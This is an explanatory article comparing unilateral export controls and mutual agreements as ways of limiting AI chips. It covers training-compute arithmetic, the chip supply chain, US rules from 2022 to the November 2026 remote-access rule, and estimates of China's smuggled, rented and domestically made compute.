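# Restricting AI chips by export control or by mutual agreement

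## Why states try to control AI through its chips

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series, are processors for training and running large AI models. The most capable models need enormous numbers of these chips, and only a few companies can make them, so governments have come to see controlling chips as a way to control AI as a whole. A state can try to stop a rival from buying them, as the United States has done with China since October 2022. Rivals could also agree to the same limits on their own chips and check that everyone complies, but so far this has only been proposed.

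### Why AI needs so many chips

A large AI model consists mostly of parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers by passing vast amounts of text and other data through the model and correcting them a little each time. Inference is the use of the finished model. Both consist mainly of multiplying grids of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations that run at the same time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, say this is why graphics processing units (GPUs) suit AI better than ordinary processors. Companies first designed GPUs to draw video game graphics, which also requires many simple calculations at once.

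Even so, a single chip is far too slow to train the largest AI models. The H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would need about 40,000 years to do that. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). By July 2024, xAI had 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis.

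The word "compute" covers all of this: the amount of calculation that someone has available or uses. For a training run, it follows from four quantities:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × seconds**

The third term is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other chips to finish. Erben and colleagues give its usual range for language models as 20% to 60%, and the usual length of a leading training run as two to four months. The European Commission (2025) has adopted the same formula in its guidelines for AI developers and allows their estimates to be off by up to 30%.

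Take Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis that SpaceXAI owns and that runs on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile from August 2026, credits the site with 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. That unit makes unlike chips comparable: as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, one divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so an H100 reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits. Suppose the whole site trains one model for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% of its peak:

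1,112,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about fourteen times the figure for Grok 4. It is a rough upper limit, since three companies share the site and some of the chips are presumably used to serve customers. Training with 16-bit numbers would halve the result, and 20% utilisation would halve it again.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, China. At the same utilisation, Horinger would have to run for more than three years to match those 90 days in Memphis. A developer with fewer chips can in principle train for longer, but Erben and colleagues report that researchers generally believe no training run is likely to last more than a year.

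An outside power can reduce two of the terms in the formula, the number of chips a rival obtains and the speed of each one. It has much less control over how long the rival runs them or how efficiently its engineers use them. An inspector can calculate an upper limit on someone's training compute from the number of chips, their type and the time available, without seeing the model.

### Why chips and not data, code or ideas

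AI depends on compute, training data, algorithms and the people who devise them, and a government that wanted to slow a rival down might try to restrict any of these. But a dataset or a program can be copied across a border in seconds, while chips are physical objects. As a result, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, large amounts of compute can be detected, their owner can keep others from using them, their capacity can be measured, and few companies produce or possess them.

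Large AI data centers are hard to hide, partly because they use so much electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power draw of the biggest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego averages about 800. A state could make its chips harder to detect by scattering them over many smaller buildings, but it would lose some efficiency.

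Chips also become outdated quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the median leading chip stops being used for frontier training 3.9 years after its release. So a country that loses access to new chips can work with its old stock for a while, but it will fall further and further behind.

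A serious objection to controlling AI through chips is that compute measures capability badly. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, largely because its data was carefully selected. Erben and colleagues add that the link between the main training phase and a model's abilities has weakened, because newer models gain much of their strength by reasoning at length while they answer. I don't think this defeats the case for controlling chips, but it does weaken rules based only on the size of a training run.

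 A model that reasons at length needs chips to do it on.

A harder problem is that efficiency gains let a country do more each year with the chips it already has, so any fixed restriction weakens over time. But the side with more chips can use the same techniques, so the gap between the two sides need not close.

### Who makes them

Production starts with design. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design them. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the US think tank IAPS, designing a leading chip takes a year or longer. Most designers don't own a factory for the next step, fabrication, in which machines build circuits on silicon discs. Nearly all of them send their designs to one company, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan.

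TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. The other scarce part is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Epoch AI calls this memory the most expensive component of an AI chip, and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

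China has a second, weaker supply chain. Huawei designs the chips, SMIC fabricates them and CXMT is building up production of their memory, all without ASML's EUV machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

No country, including the United States, controls every chokepoint in the main chip supply chain. The US government can forbid Nvidia to sell chips, but it needs the cooperation of the Netherlands on lithography, South Korea on memory and Taiwan on fabrication.

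### Who has them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving roughly 18% for the rest of the world. This is the best current estimate, and it combines customs records with China's own chip production.

An older estimate, reported by Epoch AI, was based instead on a count of known GPU clusters. For May 2025, it gave the United States about three-quarters of the total, China 15%, and all other countries about a tenth. The list of clusters covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, warns that the Chinese figures should be treated as lower bounds.

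Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. That implies a Chinese total of around 2 million, or about 12% of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. Across the smuggling range, China's share runs from 9% to 17%. Estimates differ by method, but in all of them the United States has several times China's compute.

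These figures show where chips are, not who owns or uses them. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of their data centres are abroad. Chinese companies can rent compute outside China, and a rule about shipping chips does not automatically cover remote use from another country.

### Denial and mutual limits

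| | Denial by one state | Limits that all parties accept |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Sellers in the denying state, and in other states that join it or that its law reaches | Every party, including the one in the lead |
| Who checks | The denying state's licensing and enforcement officials | The parties check one another, directly or through a body they trust |
| What it should prevent | The target catching up | Any party going beyond the agreed limit |
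| What the leader may build | As much as it likes | As much as the agreement allows |

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chip design and gave the purpose of denying it chips: "No way are we going to let them catch up." The target of such a policy has made no promises, so it breaks no commitment by stockpiling chips, buying them through middlemen or building its own industry. It also has strong reason to hide its progress. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the policy depends on governments such as those of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which generally have narrower export-control powers than the United States and have been slower to use them.

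Denial has a great practical advantage over mutual limits because it does not need the rival's consent. Mutual limits also require the leader to give up some of its freedom to build. In exchange, the leader gets a promise from the other side and a way to check it, neither of which denial can provide. Under such an agreement, a party that keeps its word has a reason to accept inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verification should detect violations, deter them, and let the parties show that they are complying. Experts disagree about how well it could do this. For checks built into the chips themselves, the board found that expert opinion ranged from the view that they would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that they are impossible.

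A government can also combine export controls with a mutual agreement. Two powers could agree to cap their own chips and to refuse to supply anyone outside the agreement. The UN board describes a related scheme in which developers register before they train a very capable model, and only certified developers from participating countries get access to large amounts of compute. Both schemes would depend on the same few suppliers. Records of what leaves TSMC's plants would help export officials find suspicious buyers and help inspectors find undeclared chips, but they would not cover the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei.

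## How US export controls on AI chips work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips companies may send abroad and to whom. For most destinations, its rules require a licence for certain chips, buyers and uses rather than banning exports outright, and the bureau can refuse to grant one. An exporter must check whether the rules cover the chip, who is buying it, which country it is going to and whose work it will be used for there. Any of these can make a licence necessary. The bureau has repeatedly rewritten these criteria since October 2022, often because companies had found legal ways around the previous version.

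### Which chips the rules cover

The main test is a score, total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo and colleagues give as:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step consists of a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Manufacturers' published speeds already count both operations, so in practice TPP is the published speed times the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia rates the A100, its leading chip before the H100, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. If a chip's score varies with the length of the numbers, the highest score counts. An H100 gets the same score at 8 bits as at 16.

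A second measure relates this score to the size of the chip:

**performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres**

For the A100, that is 4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.0. The table applies both formulas to Nvidia's published speeds. *Chip Wars* (2025), a research note from the bank MUFG, lists the same TPP values as the table for the H20 and H200, after rounding.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Within October 2022 limits? | Within October 2023 limits? |
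|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | No | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | No | No |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Yes | No |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | No | No |

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Link speed matters because thousands of chips have to exchange data during training. The A100 only just met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were almost identical to the A100 and H100 but had links slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP, more than three times the limit, and Nvidia could sell it to China until the bureau tightened the rule in late 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to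 build its language model.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed condition and introduced performance density. It wanted to close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a law firm's summary. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the wider aim of the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The 2023 rule has two tiers, but taken together they cover a data-centre chip if it meets any of these conditions:

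- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

Without the density conditions, a designer could avoid the controls by dividing a powerful chip into several small ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, well under the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4.

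Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid meeting any of the three conditions. It is a version of the H100 with fewer working cores, which brings its TPP down to 2,368, just under 2,400. This avoids the first two conditions, and the chip's large area avoids the third. At that TPP, a chip of 740 mm² or less would have a density of 3.2 or more, but the H20 measures 814 mm².

Neither formula includes memory, and the H20 kept very fast memory. Fast memory helps with inference because the chip spends much of its time waiting for the model's parameters to arrive, so a chip that is slow by the bureau's measure can still run a finished model well. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says the H20's fast memory makes it useful for large-scale AI deployment.

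### The buyer and the factory

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence for any buyer that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, regardless of where the buyer itself is located. Otherwise, a Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement for China by taking delivery in Singapore. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the bureau restated this rule in May 2026, after its decision not to enforce a later rule had left room for doubt.

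The bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers may need a licence to provide them with goods that other Chinese buyers can get without one. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the list covers only the parts of a company and the subsidiaries that the bureau has named. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. The bureau did not list Honor, so Honor could license US technology again. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but the government suspended it that November for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

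Most of these chips come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss many sales. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to a foreign-made item if the manufacturer used specified US technology, software or equipment to make it and the item is also going to a buyer, country or use that the rule covers. Almost every advanced chip plant uses some US equipment. When the bureau expanded the rule in 2020 to cover chips for Huawei, TSMC needed a US licence to fill Huawei's orders, although neither company is American.

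Later versions cover advanced AI chips generally. In May 2025 the bureau declared that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls, and warned that anyone who used them would also be violating the controls.

A factory can comply only if it knows who is behind an order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a January 2025 rule, therefore requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome this presumption if an approved or authorised company designed the chip, or in another way that the rule allows.

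### The diffusion rule

Chips can still reach China if a foreign buyer resells them, and a data centre abroad can rent out their computing power. The Biden administration tried to deal with both in its last days with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have created a licensing system for the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
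|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 close partners | No licence needed |
| II | Most of the rest of the world | Limits on total computing power, with a general authorisation for approved data centres |
| III | China, Russia, North Korea and others under US arms embargoes | Presumption that the bureau will refuse a licence |

The framework also covered the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models, because a rival that copied them would not need to train its own model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the framework's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted certain safety and security conditions.

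Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, so companies could not be sure which of its provisions still mattered.

### How officials judge an application

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an export license unless the applicant persuades them to grant it, whereas case-by-case review has no default outcome. Much of US policy on AI chip exports since 2025 has consisted of switching particular chips from one review standard to the other.

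In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. This stopped the sales, even though the H20 was below the published thresholds. The administration reversed its position in July, and in August the Bureau of Industry and Security approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. The legal basis for this payment is doubtful. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that a separate statute forbids the bureau to charge fees for export licences. Some former officials also objected that the government was trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions.

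In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China as well, this time with a 25% share for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines the legal basis for the decision. The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, and its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's B300, the best chip available in the United States, had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip China could legally buy when that was the H20, and 3.54 times once it was the H200. Trump turned down the B30A, a China-specific version of the newer Blackwell generation that Nvidia also wanted to sell, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

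The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the H200 decision into a regulation on 15 January 2026, citing the need to maintain US technological superiority. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s are now eligible for case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so the bureau appears to have set the limits to fit products already on sale. In 2022 and 2023, Nvidia had instead designed chips to fit the limits.

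The applicant also has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for US users.
- An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

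Making H200s for China could reduce the supply of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both chips use the same stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The Institute for Progress (2026), a US think tank, calculates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing performance of those H200s. This assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output at all, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

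The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remains for shipments that start outside the United States and for Chinese companies' operations in third countries. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

### The November 2026 rule

Until recently a Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement by renting computing power from chips that stayed abroad and receiving only the results. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

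On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on US chips that they could not legally import. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

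An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into an overseas data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. That is the equivalent of about 760 H100s. At 16 bits it amounts to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so a training run of 90 days at 40% of peak speed would come to:

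(7.5 × 10¹⁷) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is less than 0.5% of the estimate for Grok 4, so the rule covers rentals far too small to train a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by listing a large cluster as several smaller ones. A customer could perhaps still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, but would struggle to train a single large model that way.

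The restriction applies to overseas data centres anywhere that serve companies from embargoed countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly described it as applying to data centres in those countries. The restriction still applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator imports them for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get one or "face future export restrictions". Officials will review applications case by case. Without a licence, data centres may still run Chinese companies' commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

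The licence requirement applies when chips are moved or put to a different use abroad, and renting out compute is still not an export in itself. The provision therefore seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States.

The rule's second part concerns resale and smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. A US cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it would still need a licence to supply a Chinese customer with compute above the threshold. Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries while it works out how to comply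 (TechSpot, *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*, 2026).

The bureau also tightened the January 2025 rule for chip factories, so that designers from restricted countries have fewer ways to show that their chips are harmless, and it formally repealed the diffusion rule. Like the diffusion rule, the new approach tries to control what happens to chips in third countries, but it applies to a handful of places and a type of customer, whereas the diffusion rule set limits for most of the world.

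How well this works will depend heavily on what sellers and data centres can find out about their customers. They are liable only if they have "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which in US export law includes being aware that such use is highly probable. The bureau expects them to look into who owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. A Chinese company that rents through a convincing intermediary may still deceive an honest operator.

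### Chipmaking tools and memory

If China could import the best chipmaking machines, controls on chips would only delay its access to advanced chips. The October 2022 rule therefore covered chipmaking equipment as well. US companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make much of this equipment, but the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, and Japan's Tokyo Electron is another major supplier. The Biden administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to bring their controls closer to its own, and in 2023 both introduced new licensing rules for advanced tools.

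Deciding which machines to restrict is hardest for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before EUV. DUV light has a longer wavelength, so it prints coarser patterns, but a factory can make finer ones by exposing the same layer several times, at greater cost and with more defects. Many DUV machines also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Banning them all would disrupt a large legitimate trade, while banning only the best would still let a determined factory use the others to make finer patterns than their makers intended.

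In December 2024 the bureau added controls on multiple-exposure techniques and on tools that serve both older and advanced production. It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, many of them in the Chinese chip industry. The aim, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. The bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools and used a "Footnote 5" label on the Entity List to mark companies that face stricter limits (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the extended tool controls, so the US still relies largely on Dutch and Japanese licensing to restrict exports of those countries' machines.

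The same package of controls restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its Ascend chips. The restriction covers memory that moves more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that this generally allows exports of HBM2, a standard from about eight years ago, and blocks later standards. But the restriction applies only to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, the export rules depend on the processor's TPP and density, so China could buy the H20 with a type of memory that it could not buy separately.

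US controls on chipmaking tools have had large gaps. A bipartisan report from the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese chip companies had bought $38 billion of advanced equipment in a year, according to GuruFocus' *U.S. Eyes New Chip Export Limits After $38 Billion China Sales Surge*. This was 66% more than in 2022 and made up nearly 39% of the revenue of the five big suppliers. The committee blamed differences between US, Dutch and Japanese rules, which let foreign companies sell tools that their US competitors could not. US rules also had gaps of their own. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was still not on the Entity List in September 2025, so it could keep buying some US equipment.

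The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tighter controls on chipmaking tools and for pressure on allies to match them, but Feith writes that neither has happened yet. The administration has used some controls as leverage in negotiations with China. In 2025 it told makers of chip-design software that they would need licences to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US companies.

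## What the controls have done to China's computing power and models

The controls are meant to leave Chinese companies with fewer and worse chips, and so with less compute, so that their models are weaker or come later and China's economy and armed forces gain less from AI. The evidence for the first two steps is good. The evidence for the later steps is weaker, partly because Chinese developers have several ways around the controls and partly because nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

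### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up four sources of compute to about the end of 2025. The figures are in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
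| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million, close to the roughly 2 million implied by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished, so their agreement is mildly reassuring. But the second analyst says that the work involved a lot of guessing and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

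For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* credits OpenAI alone with 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 60% of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting only chips they bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. That share had fallen over time, and likely reasons include the controls and the enormous spending of US companies.

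Sales of the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, allow a rough estimate of how much computing power the controls denied Chinese buyers. Before April 2025, those buyers spent almost $18 billion on nearly 1.5 million H20s, which together have the computing power of about 224,000 H100s. The smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s, or more than three times the computing power. This probably overstates the loss, since the H20 is arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, according to ChinaTalk.

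### Smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents combines two methods. The first starts with chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, were diverted. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected, which gives about 530,000. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which draws on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud and could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

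Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China, though they explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China.

The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg, whose reporting Epoch AI uses, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, mostly from the newer Blackwell generation, would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is not evidence of where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

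Trade records are consistent with this. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The usefulness of smuggled chips is disputed. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that they arrive in small, irregular batches without warranties, so buyers struggle to build large systems with them. But the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations, which came out later, each involve tens of thousands of chips, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000. If those shipments reached a few large buyers, they could have supplied substantial training clusters, although Nvidia would not have serviced the chips.

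### Renting chips abroad

Renting may be China's largest source of compute, but estimates of it are the least certain. ChinaTalk based its figure of about a million H100-equivalents on tender documents and reports about particular data centres, plus an allowance for data centres nobody has found. The biggest unknown is the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies worldwide offer about 9 million H100-equivalents for rent, so the market is large enough for rentals on this scale.

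Chinese companies can probably use these overseas chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communicating over long distances, but a developer can copy its data to the foreign site first and run the whole job there. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents its training compute and prioritizes overseas providers.

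The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres therefore targets a major source of China's computing power. Even before it took effect, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and that Asian data centres were looking for US customers to replace Chinese ones. The 7% fall is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, but it could have other causes.

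### What China can make itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Since Huawei's chips are much weaker, the gap in compute is far larger: 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. Huawei's output also depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory or on a slower substitute:

| Huawei chip | Estimated 2026 output | Source of memory |
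|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from China's CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, enough to make one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026, so the restriction will have its full effect about two years late. Even the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume, and that Huawei had not named the supplier of its memory.

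Huawei's 950DT performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, half as many as the four-year-old H100. One reason is that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, lacks EUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation fits 224 million. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks, but it uses more electricity and has more parts that can fail.

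Huawei's designs also suggest that SMIC has trouble with yield, the share of processors on a silicon disc that work. Defects occur at random, so a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. With D defects per unit of area, the yield for pieces of area A is roughly:

**yield = e^(−D × A)**

Huawei's 910C chip has two pieces of silicon of about 665 mm² each, and its 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the pieces to improve yield, the share that work. For example, if half of the larger pieces worked, about 66% of the smaller ones would (0.5^(400/665) ≈ 0.66). But smaller pieces leave each finished chip with less silicon for computation.

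Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach only about 1% of Nvidia's compute output in 2028 if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory, but improvements in its chips should give it 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, so the gap would still be about 100 times. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory speed, which matters more for inference, and should reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with the roughly 100 million Nvidia would have made in 2028.

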